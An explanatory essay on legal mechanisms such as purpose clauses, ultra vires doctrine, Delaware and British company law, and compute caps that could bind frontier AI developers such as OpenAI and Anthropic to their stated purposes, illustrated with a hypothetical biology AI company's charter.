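# Legal structures that hold a frontier AI developer to its stated purpose

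## What it means to hold an AI company to its stated purpose

A company's stated purpose is its founders' account of what the company is for. Founders may put it in a legal document, on a website or in a speech, and in many cases nobody can go to court if the company later does something else. Lawyers can confine a company to certain activities from inside, through its founding document or special voting rights, or from outside, through contracts, statutes or court orders. OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), have each declared a purpose larger than making money, so whether these methods could bind such a company is a practical question.

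Suppose a group of scientists founds a company to train AI models for biology, such as models that predict how proteins fold or propose new drug molecules. The founders want the company to stay in biology. Five years later, it has good engineers, a large stock of computer chips and investors who want a bigger market, and a director proposes a general-purpose chatbot. This is an example of purpose drift, a gradual move into activities outside the stated purpose. Whether anyone can stop it depends on what the founders wrote down and who has the right to object.

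### Who runs a company, and who can change it

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person separate from the people behind it. It can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, and it continues when its members die or leave. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, founders create a corporation by filing a charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, with the state. The British counterpart is the articles of association. The charter's purpose clause states what the company is for.

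Stockholders own the company's shares and normally risk only what they paid for them. They are not liable for the company's debts unless the charter says otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. The board of directors, not the stockholders, runs the business, and officers such as the chief executive do the daily work under the board. The Delaware Code allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people, which matters to anyone who wants an outsider to guard the company's purpose.

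| Matter | Who decides under Delaware's ordinary rules |
|---|---|
| The charter, including the purpose clause | The board proposes a change; holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it |
| The bylaws (rules for internal running) | The stockholders, and the board too if the charter allows it |
| Who the directors are | The stockholders, who can usually also remove a director without giving a reason |
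| Who the officers are | The board, or whoever the bylaws name |
| Which products to build and sell | The board, and the officers under it |

How firmly a purpose clause binds a company depends largely on the rule for changing its charter. The Delaware Code allows a corporation to "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish the nature of its business" and its purposes. The board must first adopt a resolution declaring the change advisable, and a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. Once the company has sold stock, neither the board nor the stockholders can change the purpose alone. No one else, including staff, customers, donors and the public, has a vote unless the founders arranged for one. A nonstock corporation, a form that charities commonly take, has no stockholders, and a majority of its governing body can make the change by itself unless the charter also requires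 the members' consent.

If the people who want the biology developer to build a chatbot control its board and most of its shares, they can change a purpose clause that has no further protection by holding a meeting and filing the amendment.

### Aims, limits and powers

People use the word "purpose" for provisions that have quite different legal effects. A statement of aims names a goal without listing permitted activities. For the biology developer, it might read, "The purpose of the company is to improve human health through artificial intelligence." The director who wants a chatbot can argue that it serves this aim, because patients would ask it about their symptoms and its profits would pay for drug research. The Rockefeller Foundation's 1913 charter stated a similarly broad purpose, promoting "the well-being of mankind throughout the world".

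A limit on activities restricts which kinds of business a company may do, for example, "The company shall not train or sell any AI model except models that predict or design biological molecules." Training or selling a general-purpose chatbot would break that rule, no matter how much good the profits might do.

Powers are the legal capacities that a company uses to pursue its aims within its limits. A charter might provide: "The company may borrow money, buy computer chips and own shares in other companies." These powers do not define the company's line of business, just as leasing a data centre does not put a biology developer in the property business. The Delaware Code gives every corporation a long list of such powers, whether or not the charter mentions them, along with any others "necessary or convenient" to the business or purposes in the charter.

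A company's automatic powers include transacting any lawful business that the board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority". A charter that states a health purpose but doesn't mention military work might therefore not be enough to keep an AI developer from doing it. The code permits a charter to limit the company's powers, so a founder who wants to rule out military work would be safer writing that exclusion into the charter.

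A company can also keep its stated purpose out of its charter. The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman gives the example of Ben & Jerry's in *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*. The company's original purpose clause covered ice cream, other food and related business, but not the social mission it became known for. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Ben & Jerry's replaced that clause with one allowing any lawful activity and adopted a long mission statement about human needs and injustice. Pollman reports that the company has continued a wide range of work in that spirit. A mission statement can apparently influence conduct, but it lacks the legal weight of a charter provision.

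### From named activities to "any lawful business"

For most of the corporation's history, sovereigns granted charters one at a time, each for a particular activity. Pollman traces the practice to the monastery of Rebais, whose charter of 625 committed a group of monks to praying for the Church and the king. The Dutch East India Company's 1602 charter gave it exclusive sailing and trading rights. After American independence, state legislatures granted the charters, mainly for canals, turnpikes, bridges and other local services. New York's 1807 charter for the Phoenix Insurance Company even listed the kinds of insurance the company could sell.

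This narrowness suited many investors. Local farmers and merchants bought shares in companies whose services they used, and a specific purpose helped assure them that the service would continue and that no competitor or monopolist would take over the company. If the directors acted outside that purpose, shareholders could challenge the act as ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". The state could also bring a quo warranto proceeding to revoke the charter of a corporation that had abused or neglected its privileges. Pollman considers quo warranto an imperfect remedy but a powerful last resort.

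It is less clear how far governments used that last resort. In *Refraiming Corporate Purpose*, a paper still marked as a preliminary draft, Kaja surveys 1,041 British royal charters granted since 1155. He concludes that the Crown understood purpose as a restriction on a firm's range of activities and enforced that restriction. His main evidence for enforcement is the Massachusetts Bay Company, which received its charter in 1629 and lost it in 1684, after the colony had passed laws contrary to the Crown's and set up its own mint. Kaja concedes that politics played a part, but argues that the Crown still chose a slow legal route and claimed that the company had overstepped its charter.

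The case only weakly supports so general a conclusion. The company governed a colony, and its offences were mostly those of a disobedient government; it had not moved from one trade into another. The process took roughly 22 years, which is too slow to restrain a business that can change its products in months. By Kaja's own account, the official list of royal charters shows no revocation by the Crown after the reign of Charles II, which ended in 1685. The Crown could legally revoke a charter, but how much that threat restrained ordinary trading companies remains open.

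Courts could enforce a company's stated purpose more strictly than monarchs did. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether a company that made railway carriages could commission a railway. The company had bought a concession for a line in Belgium and hired Riche to build it. It later repudiated the contract, and Riche sued. The company's objects clause, the British term for a purpose clause, covered railway carriages, waggons and rolling stock, as well as the business of "mechanical engineers and general contractors", as quoted by LawTeacher, a legal education website. The Lords held that "general contractors" did not cover building a railway, though the words could be read that way, and that the contract was void.

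Lord Cairns, who gave the leading judgment, distinguished the memorandum of association, which then served as the company's charter, from the articles, which then held only its internal rules. *Secretarial practice*, an old handbook on company administration, prints the passage. Directors who broke an internal rule but stayed within the memorandum exceeded their own authority, though the act might still be within the company's powers. An act outside the memorandum was beyond the company's powers, so even a unanimous shareholder vote could not ratify it. The loss fell on Riche, an outsider. Drafters responded with long clauses listing every trade they could think of, and legislators later softened the rule, largely to protect people in Riche's position.

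In the United States, the limits themselves had by then begun to disappear, for a political reason. Legislators who granted charters one by one could reward friends and block their friends' competitors. General incorporation laws removed that opportunity by letting anyone who filed a document meeting standard conditions form a corporation. Connecticut's 1837 act still required founders to name a purpose, but it allowed manufacturing, mining, quarrying or "any other lawful business". By 1875 such laws tended to allow all lawful businesses, with exceptions mostly for railroads and banks.

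Companies also sought broader purposes. The Pennsylvania Railroad was chartered for rail transport within one state but wanted a national system. It persuaded the legislature to charter a holding company with general business purposes, then used that company to buy lines elsewhere. This example is relevant to the founders of the biology developer because the railroad expanded beyond its purpose clause by acting through a second company.

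Pollman also gives an economic reason, drawn from the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler. A specific purpose protected shareholders who used the company's road and wanted it maintained. Investors who wanted a profit cared much less where it came from, and as they came to own most companies, a specific purpose became a nuisance.

A Delaware charter need only give the company's purpose as "any lawful act or activity", and the vast majority of corporations use that wording or something as broad. The Delaware Code makes an exception for "express limitations, if any", so founders can still confine their company to a narrower purpose by writing the limits into its charter.

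### The case for confining an AI developer, and the case against

Companies stopped adopting specific purposes because investors wanted money, and any lawful business could supply it. Limits might therefore be worth having again in companies whose backers contributed for some other reason. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its first donors received no shares. Researchers may join a developer for lower pay than a rival offers because they believe in its mission. These people are more like the farmer with turnpike stock than the modern investor. A limit on the company's activities is valuable to them as a way of holding it to its promise, whatever the rest of the industry does.

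Another argument for a narrow purpose is safety. A developer that trains only molecule models never has to decide whether a general-purpose system is safe enough to release. A limit adopted early also binds managers later, when a competitor is ahead, money is short and an exception looks reasonable. But the limit binds only one company. Its rivals will presumably keep building general-purpose AI, so the total danger falls only if the company would have been among the leaders or if others accept similar limits. Narrow models can also be dangerous, since a model that designs medicines may also be able to design poisons.

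Others worry about concentration of power, because general-purpose models have uses in many industries and a company with the best models could extend its influence from one industry to the next. Americans in the early republic had similar fears about corporations, and some tried to address them by writing limits on power into charters. A limit on activities would keep a dominant AI developer within its field, but it could also leave the wider market with fewer competitors, which would itself concentrate power.

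The main objection to confinement is that the same technology can serve different lines of business. The biology developer may do better biology with a model that can read the scientific literature, write software and plan experiments, but such a model is already close to a general-purpose assistant. A clause might therefore be unable to exclude the chatbot while still allowing the best research tool.

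Markets and knowledge also change. Kaja imagines a corporation founded in the fourteenth century and still operating today, and asks whether its founders could have had artificial intelligence in mind. Founders of an AI developer face the same difficulty within years. Their company might discover a good method of screening orders for dangerous DNA, which would plainly advance human health, but find that its charter allows it only to design molecules. Such a narrow charter probably also makes it harder to raise capital, because investors cannot count on a second market if the first disappoints.

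Pollman describes a tradeoff between commitment and flexibility, in which a more specific purpose gives a company more focus and accountability but less freedom to adapt. The historical evidence for this loss of freedom is good, though it comes largely from companies whose owners wanted them to grow. The concern also applies more to a list of permitted products than to a ban on a few named activities. Founders can write a ban if they know what they most want to prevent, but to write a list they must foresee everything the company might usefully do.

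### Four kinds of drift

Founders of different companies will want to prevent different things. Four possibilities are easy to think of for an AI developer, and some are harder to detect than others.

Advertising changes who pays. The biology developer might offer its protein model free to laboratories and sell advertising space beside the results to equipment makers. A rule about which models the company may train would not cover this change, because the model and its users stay the same. But the company would now earn more when scientists spend longer on the site.

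Military work would change who the customer is, even though every contract would still concern biological molecules. A defence ministry could ask for the existing drug-design model to develop antidotes to nerve agents, and later request less defensive work.

When a company moves into consumer products, its users change, and usually the product does too. A tool for trained chemists can become an application that gives health advice to the public, which could then easily become a general chatbot. This drift is comparatively easy to see because the company has to announce what it sells.

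The developer can train more capable models than planned without adding a customer, product or source of income. Each year it uses more computing power and broader data, always for biology, until it has a system that can also do many other things. No single decision looks like a departure from its purpose, and if the charter only names a field of business, an objector can't cite a term that the developer has broken.

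## Writing a purpose clause that rules something out

Anyone who objects that a company has drifted from its purpose has to point to wording it has violated. OpenAI and Anthropic have each put a purpose into a legal document and later changed the wording. The changes mostly concern who should benefit and how careful the company should be, and do little to specify which businesses it may enter.

### What the developers have written down

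OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its first charter, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's attorney general, gave it the specific purpose to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It would also "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". To further these purposes, it could do anything a Delaware nonprofit may lawfully do. The charter did prohibit OpenAI from taking part in political campaigns, making lobbying a substantial part of its work or doing anything that tax law forbids a charity to do. These are standard terms for an American charity and have nothing to do with AI.

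OpenAI rewrote the clause in 2020. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to intervene, reproduces the new version. The purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding research, and OpenAI "may also" support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely. OpenAI replaced the open-source promise with a promise to seek to distribute the technology for the public benefit. The petitioners call that change an illegal diversion of charitable assets, but the old promise was already a weak limit, because OpenAI only had to "seek" to open its technology "when applicable", and its own board would normally decide when that condition applied.

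A different set of mission statements appears in the tax returns that OpenAI files as a charity. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024. The earliest described a goal of advancing digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2018 OpenAI dropped a sentence about working within a larger community and sharing its plans openly. In 2020 it cut "as a whole". The 2021 return replaced "digital intelligence" with building general-purpose AI, and where OpenAI had wanted to help the world build safe AI, it now planned to develop and deploy it itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely". It then cut almost everything from the 2024 return, leaving one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. (Fortune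 (2026) counts six changes, but the wording that Willison extracted shows five.)

Fortune reported that the last change removed all references to safety, which is true of OpenAI's tax return but not of the nonprofit's charter. Willison notes that the tax authority can use the statement in the return to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission. In October 2025, Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, still described OpenAI's mission as including safe development and distribution. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the mission as the charter states it and gives the same mission to OpenAI's new for-profit company, a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The charter mentions safety after the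 words "may also", which permit safety work without requiring it.

OpenAI also publishes the OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of principles, not a legal charter. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It contains one promise that would make OpenAI give something up, which is to stop competing with and start helping a careful project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a campaign of former employees and legal advocates, points out that this promise doesn't bind the company because it isn't in the PBC's legal charter.

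Anthropic has been a PBC from early on, so its charter must name a specific public benefit. Willison (2026) reports the wording from charter documents that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the benefit was responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced that phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives the same purpose.

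Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, sounds much stricter. Its launch statement promised "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, but cited no charter provision. Unless the charter repeats the promise, the board could add a second product by an ordinary decision. Anyone could check by requesting the charter from the state where the company is incorporated, as Stein-Perlman did with Anthropic's.

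### Five activities, and what the words forbid

The table applies the plain meaning of each company's purpose to actions the company might want to take, such as selling advertising, taking a military contract, launching a social app, selling chips or cloud computing, or training a much more capable model. For Safe Superintelligence, it treats the company's public promise as if it were a binding rule.

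| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling advertising | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Unclear: it could pay for the one product |
| A military contract | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden if it concerns the one product |
| A social app | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
| Selling chips or cloud capacity | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
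| Training a much more capable model | Not forbidden, and close to the purpose itself | Not forbidden if done responsibly | Not forbidden: it is the goal |

A critic could still use the wording of OpenAI's and Anthropic's purpose clauses to argue against advertising, because it gives a company a reason to hold people's attention, which may not benefit them. The board would reply that the income pays for research and free access. A judge could not settle that dispute by finding a fact, because it depends on what is good for humanity.

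The phrase "all of humanity" gives critics a somewhat stronger argument against a military contract, since a weapon used on some people hardly benefits everyone. OpenAI could answer that deterrence protects everyone. It has a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked it to disclose whether the nonprofit's safety committee reviewed the deal. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about limits on the use of its models, not its purpose clause.

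Anthropic's directors must weigh its stated benefit, but the statement of that benefit does not list the businesses they may run. Anthropic says its purpose gives the board "legal latitude" to consider the wider effects of its decisions alongside stockholders' financial interests. Directors can use that latitude to turn down a profitable but harmful product. They can also use it to enter a new line of business, such as chips, which would serve the benefit only indirectly, or a social app with no AI in it, which would not serve it at all.

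The purpose statements are weakest at ruling out more capable models. *An Open Letter* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) argues that building AGI is only a means to OpenAI's mission, and quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." On that reading, the purpose might sometimes require OpenAI to stop building it. But OpenAI (2019) described itself as pursuing the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and its tax returns for 2021 to 2023 listed building general-purpose AI as the mission itself. Anthropic's statement at least includes the word "responsible", but Anthropic also says that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, so its board could present building a more capable model as the responsible choice.

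*OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, in Tech Policy Press, proposed that the PBC's charter explain in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Such definitions would give critics a stronger basis for challenging OpenAI's conduct, but they would not keep OpenAI out of a market unless they named it.

### How lawyers emptied the old clauses

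A long and detailed clause can be as weak as a vague one. British judges resisted the long lists that followed *Ashbury* by treating one item as the main object and the others as aids to it. Lawyers then added a sentence declaring each item an independent object.

The House of Lords considered the sentence about independent objects in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918). The objects clause of the Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates company had about thirty parts. The early ones concerned rubber plantations, but another let the company deal in other companies' shares. It underwrote an oil company's share issue, promising to take any shares the public did not buy. Both companies later failed, and the rubber company's liquidator argued that the share dealing had been beyond its powers. The Lords rejected this argument because the sentence made share dealing an object in its own right. Lord Wrenbury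 complained that drafters were hiding a company's real object in a mass of words, but the registrar had accepted the document and the court had to read it as it stood.

Later drafters found a shorter way to avoid limiting a company's business. In *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966), a housebuilder's clause allowed any other business that the directors thought they could usefully combine with its existing ones. The Court of Appeal held that the directors' honest opinion was enough to bring a business within the clause. A reader judging an AI developer's purpose clause should therefore check how it ends, because even a careful account of safe medical AI limits nothing if it closes with "and any other business that the board considers beneficial".

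### Choosing the words

A purpose clause that only lists prohibited activities allows everything the founders did not name. If it bans "chatbots", the company could sell a talking research assistant and claim that it was something else. A list of permitted activities excludes anything unnamed, but people can still dispute how broadly to read each item. Drafters can write a short permitted list followed by named exclusions that apply even when an activity would otherwise fit the list.

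Each exclusion needs to depend on a fact that an outsider can check. For advertising, that fact is the source of income. For military work, it is who the customer is and whom the customer supplies, because a clause that bars sales to armed forces but doesn't cover resellers is easy to evade. A rule against consumer products can allow sales only to laboratories.

Capability is harder to measure. One option is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments already use such numbers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But compute does not reliably separate biology models from chatbots. The protein model ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. A standard estimate of training compute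 multiplies six by a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. For Meta's Llama 2, a general language model that also came as a chatbot, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, which is fewer than ESM3 took.

A fixed cap also becomes looser as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every year, after five years a company could stay under the cap with a model that would once have needed 32 times as much computing. The company could also stay under it by downloading a large model that somebody else trained and adapting it with little computing. To prevent this, the rule must count the operations used to train any model that the company builds on.

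Founders could instead cap test scores, for example by barring any model that scores above a set mark on general tasks outside biology. This addresses their concern more directly, but the company learns the score only after training, so the clause must provide for deleting or confining a model that exceeds the mark. Someone outside the company should run the test, because staff who want to keep the model have a reason not to look hard for its abilities.

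Incidental activities need a separate rule because no company can list everything it does. In *Attorney-General v Great Eastern Railway* (1880), the House of Lords held that a company may do what is fairly incidental to its authorised business unless something expressly forbids it. Delaware's "necessary or convenient" powers work similarly. An AI developer might rent out chips that are idle at night, buy more because renting is profitable, and end up in the cloud business. A drafter can prevent this by limiting incidental activities to those that serve the company's own needs, or by capping the share of computing time that outsiders may use.

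The clause also needs to cover **subsidiaries** expressly, because a parent company's charter does not by itself limit a separate company that the parent owns. The Pennsylvania Railroad used this gap to escape its own limits. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* recounts that in 2019 OpenAI moved its staff, work and computing resources from the nonprofit to a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. A parent can promise not to use any company it controls for a forbidden activity. It should also promise not to sell or license its models to an outsider for that activity, or it could profit from the chatbot without owning the business.

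The board interprets the clause day to day, and a court does so only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. If the clause refers to what "the board considers" permissible, as in *Bell Houses*, a court has little left to decide. Secrecy can have a similar effect. OpenAI's PBC must consider only its mission in "safety and security" matters, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets that phrase. Founders can define their main terms in the charter and name an independent reviewer to resolve doubts before an activity begins.

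### The biology developer writes its clause

Let the biology developer be a Delaware stock corporation. At first its founders hold most of the votes, while outside investors supply the money for chips. University and company laboratories pay for access to its models. Its lawyer offers the founders two clauses. The weak one is a single sentence:

> The purpose of the company is to advance human health and the life sciences through artificial intelligence, and to do anything incidental or conducive to that purpose.

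The strong one is a set of rules:

> (1) The company's only business is to train biological models and supply them to laboratories. A biological model may accept written instructions but produces only biological sequences, molecular structures and predictions about them. The company shall train no other model, even for its own use. (2) The company shall not use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, including those used to train any model it builds on. (3) The company shall not sell advertising, supply armed forces directly or through others, or rent out computing capacity. (4) The company may carry on incidental activities only for its own permitted work. Nothing that rules 1 to 3 forbid is incidental, whatever its purpose. (5) The company shall not use a subsidiary, investment, licence or transfer to do what it may not do itself. (6) If any director doubts that these rules allow an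 activity, the company shall not begin it until the independent reviewer agrees in writing that they do.

Some years later, the head of research proposes to train a general model on scientific papers, computer code and laboratory images "to improve protein design". The head of research may be sincere, since such a model might well help the company's biologists.

The weak clause allows the training because better protein design advances the life sciences. The company can then use the model internally, offer it to its laboratory customers as a research assistant, and let them ask it about anything. When the company later sells the same assistant to the public, the board can say that the income pays for drug research, which makes the sale "conducive" to the purpose. The clause would also allow all five activities in the earlier test, for much the same reasons.

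The strong clause blocks the proposal from the start. A general model produces prose and code, so rule 1 forbids training it even if the company never sells it. Under rule 4, the company can't justify the model by arguing that it would help with proteins, and under rule 5 it can't have a subsidiary train the model instead. Rule 3 bars advertising, military contracts and cloud sales, and a social app falls outside the only business that rule 1 allows. The company can still lawfully train a larger protein model, up to the compute cap.

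The company can still rent a general model from another developer and use it to read papers and write code. Founders who care mainly about keeping their own company in biology may be happy with that. But if they also wanted less general-purpose AI in the world, the rental fees will work against that aim, because they will help fund the other developer's models.

The strong clause also leaves a gap, because rule 1 lets a biological model accept written instructions so that scientists can describe the protein they need in plain English. To follow such instructions well, the model needs a component that processes language, which is a large part of what a chatbot needs. The company could lawfully improve that component for years, until it needed only a little more training to become a general assistant, though rule 1 would forbid that final training. The founders could close the gap by banning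 written instructions, but that would make the model less useful to scientists.

### What the narrow clause costs

The strong clause forbids some safety work. Suppose the company wants to detect customers who are trying to design a toxin. Rule 1 would bar it from training a small model to read requests and flag suspicious ones, because that model would produce judgments about people's messages and the rule allows only biological outputs. The company would have to buy a monitor from someone else, even if nobody else understood the danger as well.

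A change of method can cause the same problem. If general models prove better at designing proteins than specialised ones, the developer must keep using the worse method or try to amend its charter. It also could not make a promise like OpenAI's to stop competing with a safer project and help it, if helping meant training that project's general model. In each case, people acting on the founders' reason for writing the clause would break it.

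An exception for safety research could solve this problem, but a broad one would undo the clause. If safety research requires frontier models, as Anthropic says its own does, an exception for "work that makes AI safer" would let the biology developer train one. A tighter exception could allow only small monitoring models that the company uses on its own systems, and require the reviewer's consent in advance and again each year. The clause would then permit the misuse monitor but still forbid the general model "to improve protein design".

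## What the law does when a company acts outside its charter

Suppose the biology developer's founders adopt the strong clause, and the board later decides to train a general model. Under the rule in *Ashbury*, a contract for that purpose would have been void, and the outsider who signed it would have borne the loss. Delaware and Britain have since reversed that rule by statute. A contract that breaks the charter is now normally valid, so the charter's limit holds only if someone with the right to sue acts in time.

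### Three ways to object in Delaware

Two provisions of the Delaware Code let founders use the charter to limit what a company may do. Section 102(a)(3) allows express exceptions to a general purpose, and section 102(b)(1) allows limits on the powers of the company, its directors and its stockholders.

A charter provision can also depend on facts outside the document, including a decision by "any person or body", if the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the provision. The biology developer's strong clause depends on this rule because it relies on an independent reviewer.

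Section 124 deals with a company that exceeds its limits. No act of a corporation is invalid merely because the corporation lacked the capacity or power to do it. The Delaware Code allows people to raise the lack of power in only three kinds of case:

| Who brings the case | Against whom | What they can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A stockholder | The company | An injunction, which is a court order forbidding the act |
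| The company, or a receiver, trustee or stockholders acting for it | Present or former directors and officers | Money for the company's loss |
| The attorney general | The company | An injunction against the unauthorised business, or the company's dissolution |

Delaware adopted this rule in 1967. Vice Chancellor John Noble of the state's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, explained its purpose in *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (2012). Companies and their trading partners had both been able to use ultra vires to escape contracts, and legislators wanted people to be able to rely on an agreement. Other American jurisdictions have similar rules. The *Ultra vires* section of the District of Columbia's Code lists the same three kinds of case, but it also lets a company sue its employees and agents.

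Delaware's list does not include staff, donors, customers or the public. A scientist who joined the biology developer at lower pay because she believed in its purpose cannot seek an injunction under section 124 unless she owns stock, and an option to buy stock later is not enough.

### A cloud contract for a forbidden model

Suppose the biology developer's chief executive signs a three-year contract for $200 million of computing time. The board plans to use the time to train a general model on scientific papers and computer code, which the strong clause forbids. A founder who has left the board but kept her shares sues the company for an injunction. Section 124 sets no minimum shareholding, so she can sue even if she owns very few shares.

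The simplest order would forbid the training but leave the contract in force, since the charter allows the company to rent chips. The company could use the chip time it has bought to train protein models within its compute cap, and the cloud provider would still get paid.

If the contract commits the company to the forbidden project, for example by promising the provider a copy of the general model, the court may set the contract aside. It can do so only if every party to the contract is also a party to the lawsuit, so the founder would have to bring the provider into the case. The court must also consider the result equitable, meaning fair in the circumstances. It can award the provider or the company compensation for losses that its order causes, but not for profits they expected from the contract.

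If the provider has spent $30 million preparing a data centre and expected $50 million in profit, the court could award it up to $30 million for the preparation but nothing for the lost profit. The biology developer would presumably have to pay the award. The founder therefore has a reason to sue early, since a provider that has not yet spent anything has little to claim.

The provider cannot use the charter to get out of the deal if a better customer appears, and the biology developer cannot refuse to pay by arguing that it had no power to sign. A careful provider might still read the charter before signing, because a court deciding what is fair may have less sympathy for a company that knew about the limit.

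Section 124 sets no deadline for seeking an injunction, but an order to stop training is useless once training is over. A training run can finish within months, and nothing in section 124 requires the board to announce it. If the founder learns of the model afterwards, she can still ask the court to stop the company from selling it, because the strong clause allows the company to supply only biological models. Internal use is harder to stop because the clause forbids training a general model but not using one, which is why the company can rent one from another developer.

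The founders could bar the company from using, keeping or transferring any model it trains in breach of the charter. They could also require the board to tell a named stockholder about any large computing contract at least 60 days before signing it, because the right to an injunction may be of little use without notice.

The company could instead claim money from the directors and officers responsible. The directors who approved the contract are unlikely to sue themselves, but stockholders can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any money recovered going to the company. The claim requires the company to have suffered a loss. If it spends $200 million on the general model and earns $500 million from it, the directors will argue that it lost nothing. This remedy is therefore weakest when the forbidden business is profitable, which is also when the company has the most reason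 to continue it.

The attorney general can ask the court to stop the unauthorised business or dissolve the company. Section 284 of the Delaware Code also lets the Court of Chancery revoke a charter, on the attorney general's motion, for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. The court can then appoint a receiver to wind up the company. To pay creditors, the receiver might sell the general model and the chips to a rival whose charter does not limit its business. The court has broad power over the assets and could forbid that sale, but an injunction against the unauthorised business would serve the founders' purpose better. Neither provision gives a private person a way to make the attorney general act.

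All these remedies depend on the limit still being in the charter. Under the Delaware Code's amendment rule, a board with enough votes behind it can remove the clause and then lawfully sign the contract. It might do so while the founder's case is pending, which would leave her little to argue about. Section 124 is most useful to her if her opponents lack the votes to amend the charter or the charter makes amendment difficult.

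### The same contract in Britain

Under section 31 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles specifically restrict them. A British developer would restrict its objects in its articles, but section 39 prevents anyone from challenging the validity of the company's acts on the ground that its constitution denied it the capacity to act.

Section 40 of the *Companies Act 2006* protects outsiders more firmly than the Delaware rule does. When someone deals with a company in good faith, the law treats the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limit in its constitution. As Parliament passed it, the section also frees outsiders from any duty to ask about such limits and presumes their good faith until someone proves otherwise. Knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers does not by itself count as bad faith. The cloud provider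 could therefore read the articles, see that they forbid the general model, and still have an enforceable contract.

In Britain, a shareholder or other member of a company can ask a court to stop an act beyond the directors' powers, but cannot stop the company from doing what it is already legally obliged to do because of an earlier act. Signing a contract therefore matters more in Britain than in Delaware, where a court may set a signed contract aside.

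| Stage | Delaware | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The board has agreed to the deal but nobody has signed | A stockholder can ask the court to forbid the forbidden project | A member can ask for the same |
| The company has signed but not begun training | The court can forbid the training and may set the contract aside | A member cannot stop anything the contract obliges the company to do |
| Training has finished | A stockholder can ask the court to forbid later unauthorised acts, such as selling the model | A member can do so too, unless the company is already bound to perform them |

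The British case could depend on the terms of the cloud contract. If the company has promised only to pay for computing time, a member could still ask the court to forbid the training, because the company can pay without training the model. If it has promised to train the model and deliver a copy, it is too late for a member to have the training stopped.

Insiders get less protection under section 41, which lets the company cancel a transaction that depends on section 40 if the other party is one of its directors or someone connected to a director. The insider and any director who authorised the transaction must also hand over their gains and cover the company's loss. So if a director of the biology developer owned the cloud provider, the developer could probably cancel the contract. But a provider that only holds shares in the developer is not an insider under this rule.

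Section 42 also makes an exception for charities. An outsider generally loses protection if it knew both that the company was a charity and that the act was beyond its powers. A limit in a British charity's constitution can therefore affect a cloud provider that knew both facts in a way that the same limit in an ordinary company's constitution cannot.

### Greenfield's argument from unlawful acts

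Most companies have no limit on their line of business for a stockholder to enforce. Kent Greenfield, a law professor at Boston College, argued in his 2001 article *Ultra Vires Lives!* that they are all still limited to lawful conduct. As BC Law Magazine's *Novel Theory Gets Its Day in Court* explains, he reasoned that states charter corporations only for lawful purposes, so an illegal act is beyond a corporation's powers and a stockholder can sue to stop it. Greenfield developed the idea after working on an unsuccessful lawsuit against the oil company Unocal over alleged human rights abuses in Burma. He applied it to illegal conduct abroad and to breaches of international law, where local authorities might be unable or unwilling to act.

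In *Ultra Vires Statutes* (2009), Adam Sulkowski applied the argument to pollution. American courts had made it harder for citizens to sue polluters by requiring plaintiffs to show a particular injury of their own. Sulkowski proposed that campaigners buy a share in the polluting company and sue as stockholders instead. By his count, 47 states and the District of Columbia required corporations to limit themselves to lawful activities, and 49 states allowed stockholders and attorneys general to act against illegal ones.

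The wording of Delaware's statute gives Greenfield some support. A company whose charter authorises "any lawful act or activity" has no obvious authority to act unlawfully. But section 101 of the code lets people form a corporation for "any lawful business or purposes", and one could read that as a rule about the kind of business. A chemical company that breaks a pollution rule is still in the lawful business of making chemicals, whereas a company formed to sell stolen goods is not in a lawful business.

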